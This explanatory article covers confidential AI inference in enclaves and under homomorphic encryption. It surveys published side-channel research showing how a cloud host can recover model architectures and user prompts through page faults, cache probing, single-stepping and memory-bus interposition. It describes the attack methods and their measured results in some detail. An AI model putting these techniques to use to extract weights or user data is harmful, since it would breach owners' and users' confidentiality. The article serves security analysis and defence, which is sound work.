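# What execution patterns reveal about model weights in enclave-based and homomorphically encrypted inference

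## What is confidential inference, and from whom is the model hidden?

Confidential inference means running a trained machine-learning model so that the operator of the machine cannot read the user's data, the model, or both. The operator, also called the host, is whoever controls the machine and its system software, usually a cloud provider. The two main methods are running the model in an enclave, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, and using fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted throughout.

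Enclaves and homomorphic encryption both hide the values in a computation, but an operator can still observe some of the order, timing and size of the program's operations and memory accesses. These observable features are the program's execution pattern. A company that runs its proprietary model on somebody else's hardware would want to know how much of the model the operator could rebuild from that pattern.

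### Weights, architecture and inference

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. For example, a single unit in one layer might receive the inputs 3 and 4. It multiplies each input by a stored number, say 2 and −1, and adds another stored number called a bias, say 5, to get 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 + 5 = 7. It then applies a simple function, often one that keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. The stored numbers, including the biases, are the model's weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. Inference means running the trained model on inputs to produce outputs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

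A model's architecture consists of its layers and their types, sizes and connections, but not the trained weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it as the order and layout of the mathematical operations. By that definition, an execution pattern should reveal at least some of the architecture, because the pattern also consists of operations of certain sizes in a certain order. Weights are numerical values, so the pattern reveals them only if something in the code or hardware makes it depend on values.

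The same paper put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes a great deal of computing, data and skilled work, but copying its weights takes very little. Anyone with both the weights and the architecture can run the model on their own machines without paying its owner or keeping the owner's safeguards. If the model has dangerous capabilities, this is a security problem as well as a commercial one. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for weights. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that the top two are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers, including nation-states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models that need either of these levels.

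### Enclaves and attestation

On an ordinary computer the operating system can read the memory of any program it runs. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of all of them. An operator who controls either could copy a model's weights as soon as a program loads them.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), uses hardware to remove this power. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks reads from outside, even by the operating system's kernel. It also disables the debugging tools that would let an operator step through the program, and it can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running.

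An enclave can hold anything from one program to a whole virtual machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes how early designs, such as Intel's SGX, offered little memory and required purpose-built software. Later came confidential virtual machines, such as those based on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which run general applications without special code.

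*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes attestation in a chat service that runs on a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to run large models. The server first uses keys that the manufacturers burned into the chips to prove that both are genuine and running in confidential mode. The user's software then compares the fingerprint of the virtual machine that the enclave started from with the fingerprint the developers published. If the two match, the user sends encrypted prompts, which only the enclave decrypts. The enclave encrypts and signs its response before sending it.

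A model owner can use the same mechanism to deliver weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the weights are stored encrypted, and a separate key server holds the decryption key. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key, and sends it to the enclave. Only that enclave can recover the decryption key, so the weights stay encrypted on the operator's disks and network.

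The program that does all this is usually not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains nothing specific to the model and whose source code every party can audit. An operator may therefore know all of the loader's code without knowing the architecture or weights it loads.

Large models run mostly on GPUs and similar accelerators, which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. Some accelerators, such as the H100, have this protection built in. They receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and encrypt what they send back. Engineers can also connect an accelerator without built-in protection to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second method "is not airtight", because data passes unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator, and that it may be open to some side-channel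 attacks. These attacks exploit unintended sources of information, such as timing, memory accesses or message sizes.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

FHE removes the need to trust the machine with plain values at all. Write Enc(a) for the encrypted form of a number a, and Dec for decryption. An FHE scheme supplies two operations on ciphertexts, written here ⊕ and ⊗, that correspond to addition and multiplication on the numbers inside:

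Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b

Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

(In many schemes that suit neural networks, the equalities hold only approximately, with a small rounding error.) The evaluator, the party that carries out these operations, does not need the decryption key. For the earlier unit with inputs 3 and 4, an evaluator that receives encryptions of the two inputs, the two weights and the bias can produce an encryption of 7 without learning any of the six numbers.

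The next step in the network is harder, because keeping positive results and replacing negative ones with zero is neither a sum nor a product. Designers often substitute a polynomial, which uses only additions and multiplications to approximate the original function over the relevant range. Each ciphertext also contains a little random noise, which grows with every operation and fastest under multiplication. If the noise grows too large, decryption gives the wrong answer, so long computations need a slow refreshing step called bootstrapping.

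In homomorphic encryption, the evaluator cannot read the encrypted values, so it cannot branch on them. It follows a fixed list of operations, called a circuit, whatever the values are. In an enclave, by contrast, the program handles plain values and could behave differently for each one.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is slower than enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention homomorphic encryption only in a footnote, where they judge it too immature for the scale and performance that AI inference requires. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for serving language models from enclaves, calls enclaves "a far more practical path". FHE's advantage is that its secrecy rests on the hardness of a mathematical problem, whereas an enclave's secrecy depends on a chip maker having built the chip correctly and kept its signing keys safe.

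### Who holds the weights in plain form

Inference involves three parties: the model owner, the user who supplies the input, and the operator. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, and whether an operator can steal a model depends on which two.

In the simplest arrangement, the operator owns the model and runs it on its own machines, and users send it their inputs. An enclave or FHE can hide those inputs from the operator's staff. With FHE, the user encrypts the input under a key that only the user holds, and the operator combines the encrypted input with its own unencrypted weights. Because the operator already has the weights, theft by the operator is not a concern. The operator may still want to hide the model from users. The strongest form of that protection is called circuit privacy, which an FHE scheme has if its result reveals nothing about the computation beyond the output.

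An enclave lets an owner run its model on another party's machine without handing the model over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three reasons to do this: to use a cloud provider, to place the model closer to its users for faster responses, or to install it on a customer's premises. The owner keeps its original copy, and the only other unencrypted copy exists inside the enclave. The operator has ciphertext and whatever it can observe from outside the enclave.

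Many model owners would find it convenient to rent the key server from the same cloud provider that runs the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider would then have access to both the encrypted weights and the system that decrypts them, and could bypass its own access rules to obtain the weights without a side channel.

An owner can also encrypt the weights with FHE and let a third party evaluate the model. The evaluator's machine never holds an unencrypted copy of the weights, but the evaluator needs some description of the circuit to run it. Someone must decrypt the result, and under an ordinary single-key scheme, anyone who can do that could also decrypt the weights if they obtained the ciphertexts. The owner must therefore keep the key or use a scheme that splits it between several parties.

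So the operator can steal the model only when the owner's model sits on someone else's machine, in an enclave or in encrypted form. Real services can combine these arrangements. An AI company that rents its servers is the operator to users who worry about their prompts, but it is also a model owner whose model the cloud provider could steal.

### Semi-honest and active operators

How much an operator can learn also depends on whether it follows the protocol. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it observes. A semi-honest host starts the enclave as agreed, delivers its messages, and records what it sees while doing so. An active adversary departs from the protocol, for example by interrupting the program or substituting messages.

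The distinction between semi-honest and active evaluators also applies to FHE. A semi-honest evaluator computes the agreed circuit, while an active one might compute a different circuit and return that result instead. FHE alone gives the other parties no way to detect the substitution. With an enclave, attestation exposes a swapped program, but the host still controls everything around the program.

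Pattern Labs and Anthropic plan for an active attacker who has complete control over every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. That is a sensible assumption for a valuable model. A defence that holds only against semi-honest parties may fail against a determined operator. An attack that a semi-honest operator can carry out is especially troubling, because the operator does nothing that anyone could later identify as tampering.

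The paper is less categorical about side channels. It counts cache attacks and other side-channel attacks on memory isolation among the "systemic risks", which come with the underlying components regardless of what the owner builds on them, and it acknowledges that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model. It also cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose stated aim is to make attacks by a platform's operator economically or logically unviable, which is a weaker goal than making them impossible. A chip maker can therefore truthfully say that the host cannot read enclave memory, even if a side channel reveals part of its contents.

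### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers use phrases like "model extraction" for several different results, four of which are worth distinguishing: recovering the architecture, recovering the exact weights, building a working substitute, and recovering the user's input.

An operator who recovers the architecture knows the shape of the model but none of its trained numbers. For example, an operator who learns that a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, each output with its own bias, knows that the layer has 1,001,000 weights but not their values. How much this matters depends on the owner, since some publish their architectures and others treat them as trade secrets.

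Recovering the exact weights is the most serious outcome for the owner, since the weights and architecture together amount to a full copy of the model. Computers store weights to a limited precision, so a recovery can be exact only up to rounding. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, also gives different lists of numbers that compute the same function, so researchers commonly accept a recovery up to such reorderings.

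A working substitute is a new model that gives similar answers to the original, though its weights may be entirely different. Researchers judge it by its accuracy on a test set or by how often it agrees with the original, and an attacker can build one that scores high on either measure without knowing any of the original weights. A customer with no access to the machine can sometimes train a substitute using only the model's answers. A good substitute is therefore evidence of a side-channel leak only to the extent that the execution pattern made it better than one trained on the answers alone.

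If an operator works out a user's prompt or image from memory accesses, confidential inference has failed to protect the user's data, but the owner's model may still be safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting the model as independent aims, each with its own design, and a system may implement either or both.

### What companies protect today

Most company announcements concern user data. Apple, Google and Meta all run enclave-based services of this kind in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the LessWrong forum. The essay says these services have real benefits for both user privacy and weight security, but notes that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, among others. Google Cloud now also hosts part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, so that part of Apple's service runs on Google's machines. Google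 describes this arrangement mainly in terms of Apple's privacy commitments to users.

OpenAI's Private Inference fits the same pattern. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted on their way through attested, isolated hardware, so OpenAI's own engineers should be unable to read them. A companion system searches for misuse across related interactions. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity and never the content. Private Inference is designed to keep customers' data from OpenAI, which owns the model, and neither source mentions protecting the weights.

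OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes giving GPUs their own cryptographic identities, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU and only authorised parties' GPUs can decrypt them. The document presents this as something new hardware could make possible, so it should not be read as a description of Private Inference.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the post that accompanied the 2025 paper, gives the security of model weights and the privacy of users as the two reasons for the work. In the design it outlines, a small trusted loader decrypts the weights and never releases them, and the rest of the inference server handles only encrypted data. The post describes this as early research and acknowledges that methods for sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not yet well established, so for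 the time being Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for physical and hypervisor security. Those providers are the operators from whom a model owner would want to hide the weights, so the planned system would guard against many thieves but, at that stage, only partly against a hostile operator.

Cohere, another model developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that inference runs in a confidential virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator cannot read, and that an independent service from Intel checks the attestation before a customer sends any data. The check is for the customer's benefit, but the memory protection also hides any weights in the machine's memory from the cloud operator.

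The clearest attempt to protect a model from the party running it is the Weight Custody Manifest from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the system keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the owner's conditions. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, says it "protects the model from the customer". OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature does not show whether it came from an authorised key or from one that an attacker had already extracted from the hardware.

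Outsiders have trouble checking several of these designs. *OpenPcc* objects that Google's Private AI Compute is closed-source, with no program file to inspect, and that the Anthropic paper gives a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. Open code has not prevented failures either. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, recounts two incidents from November 2026 at smaller providers of enclave-based inference. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited flaws in the serving software and ran malicious code. These failures of configuration and software are in principle repairable. Leakage through execution patterns can occur even in an enclave that is switched on, correctly attested and running exactly the code its owner approved.

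## What can the host of an enclave observe while a model runs?

An enclave stops the host from reading its memory, but the host still runs the machine. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues), a study of side channels in Intel's confidential virtual machines, lists three jobs that the host keeps: scheduling (deciding when each program gets the processor), memory management, and input and output. The enclave also shares caches and memory controllers with the host's own software.

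Chip makers deliberately left these jobs with the host because a cloud provider has to be able to move a customer's virtual machine, reclaim memory or switch the machine off. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, a Google review, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) explain that TDX aims to protect confidentiality and integrity but not availability, because a host can always deny an enclave the resources it needs. SEV-SNP likewise leaves resource allocation and scheduling to the hypervisor, according to an AMD presentation by Singh. But a host that allocates memory and processor time inevitably learns something about how the enclave uses them.

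How much the host learns depends on whether it only watches the machine's ordinary operation, manipulates the enclave's execution, or attaches equipment to the hardware.

### Watching ordinary operation

The crudest information is size. The host passes encrypted messages between the enclave and its users, and ordinary encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. The host also stores the encrypted weights and allocates the enclave's memory, so it knows the size of both. If the encrypted file is 140 gigabytes and the owner stores each weight in two bytes, the model has about 70 billion weights. A semi-honest operator learns these sizes, and how long the enclave takes to answer each request, in the course of its normal work. Totals like these reveal little about how the layers are connected.

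Processors also have performance counters, which record events such as cache misses. Quality-of-service features, which providers use to share a machine among customers, can record how much cache and memory bandwidth each virtual machine uses. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) responds to researchers who showed how a malicious hypervisor could use five such features against SEV-SNP machines. Some of the five only monitor, while others let the hypervisor set limits.

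On many processors, system software can also read power consumption. A power reading covers everything a core or chip did over some interval, so it does not identify any particular memory address. But the energy an instruction uses can depend slightly on the numbers it handles, so power readings could reveal something about those numbers even when the order of operations never changes.

### Page accesses

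Computers allocate memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). At four bytes per weight, the earlier example layer of 1,001,000 weights takes up 978 pages. The system software keeps tables that record where each page is and whether a program may use it. When a program tries to use an unavailable page, the processor pauses the program and alerts the system software. This is called a page fault. Ordinary systems rely on page faults constantly, for example to fetch a page back from disk.

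A hostile host can deliberately make memory pages unavailable and record the page faults that occur when the enclave tries to access them. Xu, Cui and Peinado introduced this "controlled channel", according to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025), a study of weight recovery from SGX enclaves. A page fault either happens or does not, so the record contains no measurement noise. Researchers have used such faults to extract text, images and full cryptographic keys from SGX enclaves.

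Once the host has made a page available again, further accesses to it cause no fault. The host therefore cannot tell from faults how many times a loop runs if it stays within one page of code and one page of data. On SGX, the host can partly make up for this by monitoring status bits in the page tables, which show whether a program has used or changed a page.

In every case the host learns which page the program touched but nothing about the page's contents. One page holds 1,024 four-byte weights. If a program reads each layer from beginning to end regardless of the weights' values, two models with the same architecture but different weights produce the same page trace.

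### Cache lines

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. It moves data in lines of 64 bytes, so a page contains 64 lines and each line holds sixteen four-byte weights. Since the host and the enclave share caches, the enclave's accesses can change how long the host's accesses take, and the host can measure the difference.

Older cache attacks often observed groups of cache lines, so unrelated activity in the same group disturbed the results. Hornetz and colleagues found that on TDX the host can observe a single line, from any core and without pausing the virtual machine. On one processor, the host's test read took about 350 clock cycles if the enclave had not touched the line, and over 150 cycles more if the enclave had read it. The delay was even longer if the enclave had written to the line, so the host could also tell constant data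 from data that changes.

A safeguard in Intel's TDX hardware accounts for part of this precision. The cache can hold only one version of a memory address at a time, where the versions differ in their encryption key (Intel, 2026). Intel added this rule to prevent untrusted software from attacking enclave memory through the cache, but acknowledges that it can also create a more precise side channel, down to the individual cache line.

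Cache probing falls between observing an enclave and manipulating it. The enclave can keep running, but the host does more than record what it would have seen anyway. It makes memory accesses that aren't needed to manage the machine, and these push the enclave's data out of the cache.

### Running an enclave one instruction at a time

Operating systems interrupt running programs many times a second to give others a turn. A host that controls the timer can interrupt an enclave far more often, even after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. By combining single-stepping with page monitoring, the host can list the pages each instruction touched. It can then distinguish a loop that ran three times from one that ran three hundred times, which page monitoring alone can miss.

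The host can also count instructions between two events. For example, if a function executes 20 instructions for a negative number and 35 for a positive one, the host can tell the number's sign from the count, even though it cannot read the number.

On SGX, single-stepping is essentially perfect. Spielman and colleagues explain that the open-source framework SGX-Step advances an enclave by one instruction or none, never by several, and that the host can tell which happened. Wilke's doctoral dissertation shows that SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to single-stepping.

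Intel built a countermeasure into TDX. When it detects suspicious interrupts, it lets the virtual machine run a random number of instructions before the host regains control. *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) got around the detection and single-stepped TDX reliably. It also showed that the countermeasure left traces in the cache, from which the host could infer how many instructions the virtual machine had executed. Intel then strengthened the countermeasure, which stopped all the known attacks. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) predicted and steered the improved version's behaviour and single-stepped TDX with over 99.99% accuracy, which was more accurate than single-stepping without any countermeasure. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel has announced plans to fix this flaw too.

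Slow stepping limits what an operator can do with the TDX result. Rauscher and colleagues needed 3.7 milliseconds per step. A language model with a billion weights uses nearly all of them to produce each token, the word or part of a word it outputs at a time. Even if every instruction handled 64 weights, stepping through the arithmetic for one token would take about 16 hours. Single-stepping is therefore practical only for short stretches of code, and Hornetz and colleagues point out that a simple time limit would expose a long attack. Short stretches may still be enough if the code in them depends on a secret. *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX*, a conference talk, describes how repeated stepping can also let an attacker examine the timing or power use of individual instructions, whereas an ordinary measurement combines many.

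A host that single-steps a program or withdraws pages just to provoke faults exceeds the semi-honest model, because it is tampering with the execution in ways that running the program doesn't require. Both techniques are still within the vendors' threat models, which assume that the operating system may be hostile. Spielman and colleagues take Intel's standard threat model for SGX to include an attacker with full control of the system software, and Swidowski and colleagues describe the TDX model as covering a malicious hypervisor, operating system and firmware. A model owner who relies on an enclave for protection against the cloud provider should therefore expect this kind of manipulation, which attestation does not detect.

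### Encrypted memory and physical attacks

Encrypted memory can also leak information. Intel says its memory encryption works on 16-byte blocks, four to a cache line, and that the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Anyone who sees the ciphertext at an address before and after a write can therefore tell whether the value changed. This is called a ciphertext side channel, and it could leak information about weights if a program writes values derived from them to memory.

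Whether host software can read an enclave's ciphertext depends on the processor. On TDX, software outside the enclave that tries to read protected memory gets a fixed pattern instead. On earlier SEV-SNP processors, the hypervisor could read the ciphertext without extra equipment. *SNPeek* (2026), AMD's reply to another side-channel study, points to a feature on Zen 5 processors that hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Where the processor hides the ciphertext, an operator has to attach equipment to the memory to see it.

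Physical attacks of this kind differ from pattern leakage because they can defeat the encryption or the attestation itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, using a device they built for under $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its current-generation DDR5 memory. By matching repeated ciphertexts, they extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false attestations for both SGX and TDX. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for confidential GPUs while running the work without any enclave protection. An operator who can forge attestations has little need to study execution patterns, because it could use a false attestation to get the key to the weights from a model owner's key server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution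 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) class such attacks as out of scope. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to how people use the technology, because the vendors designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but many applications adopt them to avoid trusting the operator.

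### How SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP compare

The host can observe page and cache activity under SGX, which protects single programs, and under TDX and SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines, but how directly it can do so differs among the three.

| Channel and finest detail | What the host must do | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message, file and memory sizes (totals) | Watch | Visible | Visible | Visible |
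| Power and usage counters (totals over an interval) | Watch | Varies by processor | Varies by processor | Zen 5 protects performance counters |
| Page accesses (4 KiB) | Manipulate | Host controls the page tables | Host can block pages through Intel's interface | Host controls page permissions |
| Cache lines (64 bytes) | Manipulate | Exposed | Exposed, to the exact line | Exposed |
| Single-stepping (one instruction) | Manipulate | Reliable | Possible despite two versions of a countermeasure | Reliable |
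| Encrypted contents (16 bytes) | Watch on older AMD chips, otherwise touch the hardware | Physical access | Physical access | Host could read them before Zen 5 |

TDX restricts the host the most. Trusted Intel software, called the TDX module, manages the page tables that the host would otherwise control. But the host still needs to move pages and migrate running virtual machines, and the interface for those tasks lets it block and unblock individual pages. Hornetz and colleagues used this interface to rebuild the page-fault channel that the design was meant to close.

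A virtual machine makes the host's search harder. The host sees the addresses that the guest operating system has assigned, and the guest scatters a program's data over pages in an order the host cannot predict. The host has to work out what each page contains before it can interpret a trace.

### What TDXRay recovered

TDXRay, presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, combines page blocking with cache measurements and lets a host record which 64-byte cache lines an unmodified virtual machine uses. The researchers tested three Intel server processors from successive generations, the Xeon Silver 4510, Xeon Gold 6526Y and Xeon 6736P, and found all three vulnerable.

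They first tested a standard benchmark, an old lookup-table version of the AES cipher that its developers now disable by default. On the Xeon 6736P, the two most reliable measurement methods recovered part of the key's first byte in all 1,000 runs. Rauscher and colleagues had already used another cache method to recover a full AES key from this type of implementation on TDX.

The second test used language models. Before a model can process a prompt, software called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces and looks up each piece's number in a table. The text determines which parts of the table the tokenizer reads. The researchers ran two small models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights, and tried to recover 500 single-sentence questions from one trace each. A separate language model then isolated the prompt from the recovered fragments. The results were on average 91.5%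 similar to the original questions for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma, measured by the number of characters that needed correction. Of the 500 questions, 287 were recovered perfectly for Llama and 316 for Gemma.

Another experiment, on 500 invented personal profiles, recovered complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The virtual machine had one virtual processor, the researchers fixed the clock speeds, and they had already located the tokenizer's table in memory, a one-time job that took about six hours for Llama. They also needed the model's vocabulary, though not its weights. Custom models often inherit a public vocabulary from the open model they are based on. A busy server would probably produce noisier traces. But the attack needs no cooperation from the guest, and tokenizing a prompt under observation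 took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma, which a user would barely notice.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) add on the project's website that they did not test AMD's or Arm's designs, whose hardware interfaces differ, and stress that they never broke the encryption.

They recovered the user's input, not the model's weights, because the tokenizer's memory accesses depended on the text. The worrying part for a model owner is that a host can follow the memory accesses of ordinary software inside a protected virtual machine with very little noise, at a resolution of sixteen four-byte weights.

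### What the vendors promise

Intel and AMD do not treat this leakage as a defect in their products. Intel's documentation for SGX developers states that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and leaves that protection to them. In *TDXRay* (2026), its reply to the newer research, Intel attributes the leak to secret-dependent memory accesses and "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources. AMD similarly replied to the SNPeek study that the techniques were already known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP.

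Intel and AMD both leave the remedy to software developers. Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) recommends keeping a program's sequence of steps and memory accesses the same whatever the secret is. AMD recommends constant-time algorithms, whose branches, memory accesses and timing do not depend on secret values.

In Google's review of TDX, Swidowski and colleagues found one vulnerability that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine and four that leaked confidential memory from the TDX module. Intel fixed all five. The reviewers acknowledged the known risk of side-channel attacks but excluded leaks of memory access patterns from their assessment. Hardware makers do, however, now defend against some side channels that they once left to others. Intel has a countermeasure against single-stepping, and AMD hides ciphertext.

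Asking developers to do the rest is reasonable for cryptography, where specialists maintain small libraries and check them for this problem, but it is harder to defend for inference. Spielman and colleagues point out that machine-learning frameworks rely on general mathematical functions optimised for speed, and that researchers have paid less attention to side channels in this code. Hornetz and colleagues argue that application developers lack practical tools even to assess the leakage. Careful source code may not be enough either, since Intel warns that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add early exits to make the code faster. A developer who follows the vendors' advice therefore has to check the machine code that the enclave will run.

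## Can the host work out the model's architecture?

Even code that treats every weight alike has to follow the model's architecture. It runs the layers in order, calls the right function for each one and repeats the arithmetic as often as the layer's size requires. A host that can observe these steps learns about the architecture without reading any weights. Under favourable conditions, it can learn nearly the whole architecture. Researchers have recovered the architectures of small image-recognition networks from SGX enclaves with average accuracies above 93%.

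### Why the architecture shows

Machine-learning libraries use separate functions for each type of layer, so the sequence of functions reveals the sequence of layers. The layers in the earlier examples are fully connected, meaning every output depends on every input. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. A pooling layer has no weights and shrinks the image, for example by keeping only the largest number in each small window.

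A layer's size determines how many times its loops repeat, how much memory its weights fill and how long it runs. Suppose two fully connected layers both take 1,000 inputs, but one produces 1,000 outputs and the other 2,000. The wider layer does twice as many multiplications and reads twice as many weights from memory, so on the same machine it takes about twice as long. Retraining either layer changes the values of its weights but none of these quantities.

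| Fully connected layer | Multiplications | Bias additions | Memory at four bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 978 pages |
| 1,000 inputs, 2,000 outputs | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,956 pages |
| 2,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,955 pages |

Rough measurements can leave several possibilities open. The layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes about as long as the one with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, and its weights fill only one page less. A host that knows only the running time and approximate memory use could not tell the two apart, but a host that could also count the bias additions could. Neighbouring layers also narrow the choice, because one layer's outputs are usually the next layer's inputs.

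*Slalom* (2018), a design for running neural networks with the help of trusted hardware, treats side channels as a minor concern for this kind of computation because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. That helps a user hide an image, but it gives the model's owner less protection, because the same pattern recurs with every request and a host can average out the noise by repeating its measurements.

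### Early attacks through the cache

The first researchers to recover model architectures through processor caches assumed the attacker was another program on the same machine, which is weaker than the host because it has no control over the system software.

In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) monitored which functions of a machine-learning library a network called. Their attack, DeepRecon, required the attacker and the victim to share one copy of the library in memory, so that cache timing revealed when the victim had used a function. It sent no queries to the model. From a single run of each network, DeepRecon recovered the number, types and order of the layers in the image classifiers VGG19 and ResNet50, but not details such as the number of outputs or the size of the filters.

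In *Cache Telepathy* (2020), Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas tried to infer those sizes. Libraries compute fully connected and convolutional layers mostly by multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The layer's settings determine the dimensions of these matrices. For example, 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of an image's three colour channels, become a matrix with 64 rows and 27 columns. Fast libraries split large matrices into blocks of a known size, so the number of blocks indicates the dimensions.

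Cache Telepathy narrowed the possible architectures to a shortlist. It cut the possibilities from more than 5.4 trillion to 16 for the distinct layers of VGG-16, and from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for the distinct modules of ResNet-50. The starting figures count only plausible settings and apply to an attacker who already knows the number and types of the layers. These results are for the OpenBLAS library. Against Intel's MKL library, the version of the attack that needed no shared memory left more candidates, 1,936 for VGG-16 and 5.7 × 10¹⁵ for ResNet-50, because MKL handles small matrices differently.

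A shorter shortlist helps an attacker who wants a substitute model, because they may have to train every candidate. Yan and colleagues estimated that, at the cloud prices of the time, this would cost about $2,000 for 16 candidates and $74,000 for 512.

GANRED, another attack from 2020, does not need shared memory or knowledge of the library's code. The attacker builds its own network and adjusts it until its cache activity matches the victim's. According to the University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*, GANRED can identify the exact structure rather than a shortlist of candidates, and the effort grows only linearly with the number of layers.

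Much of this work does not apply to enclaves. Park, Kong and colleagues point out in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that SGX forbids an enclave to share memory pages with other programs, which rules out DeepRecon. Cache Telepathy and GANRED are harder to carry out on modern Intel Xeon server processors, whose last-level cache does not automatically hold a copy of everything in the cores' private caches. GANRED also assumes that the victim's settings come from a list chosen in advance. Other researchers have recovered architectures from power readings, but recent Intel updates make those readings less precise when SGX is in use.

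These obstacles apply to particular techniques, and an enclave's host has powers that a neighbouring program lacks. TDXRay, for example, could observe individual cache lines on TDX, but it used this to recover prompts and did not try to reconstruct an architecture.

### Recovering architectures from SGX enclaves

Park and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, tried to recover the architectures of models running inside SGX without knowing beforehand what type of network was running. They single-stepped the enclave and recorded how long each instruction took. One timing gives very little information because many instructions take similar times, but a long series forms patterns that the team had learned to recognise from its own models built with the same library.

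They tested three libraries: Google's TensorFlow Lite, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and Darknet, which researchers often use in work on SGX. For each library, they tried to reconstruct 100 randomly generated networks. They scored each reconstruction by the share of the network's layers and layer settings it got right.

| Result | Darknet | TensorFlow Lite | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 97.3% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
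| Lowest score for a single model | 75.0% | 68.2% | 65.5% |
| Number of filters in convolutional layers | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| Number of outputs of fully connected layers | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Window size and step in max-pooling layers | 71% | 58% | 72% |

The number of layers was correct for every model in all three libraries. One wrong setting lowers a model's score only a little, so an average score of 97.3% does not mean that 97.3% of the models were recovered without error.

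For Darknet, Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.2% for the number of layers, their types and several settings, such as which simple function a layer applies to its results. These features all show in the sequence of functions. Average accuracy was 90.9% for eight other settings, which the team had to infer from the loops and branches inside functions. Two max-pooling settings account for most of the gap, and the other six average 97.5%. Most settings affect several functions, so misreading one function need not spoil the result, but the pooling settings show in only one.

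The random networks were a fairly easy test. The team generated the Darknet test models by the same rules as the models it had learned from, choosing from 24 combinations of layers and fixed lists of settings, but real owners do not follow those rules when they design a model.

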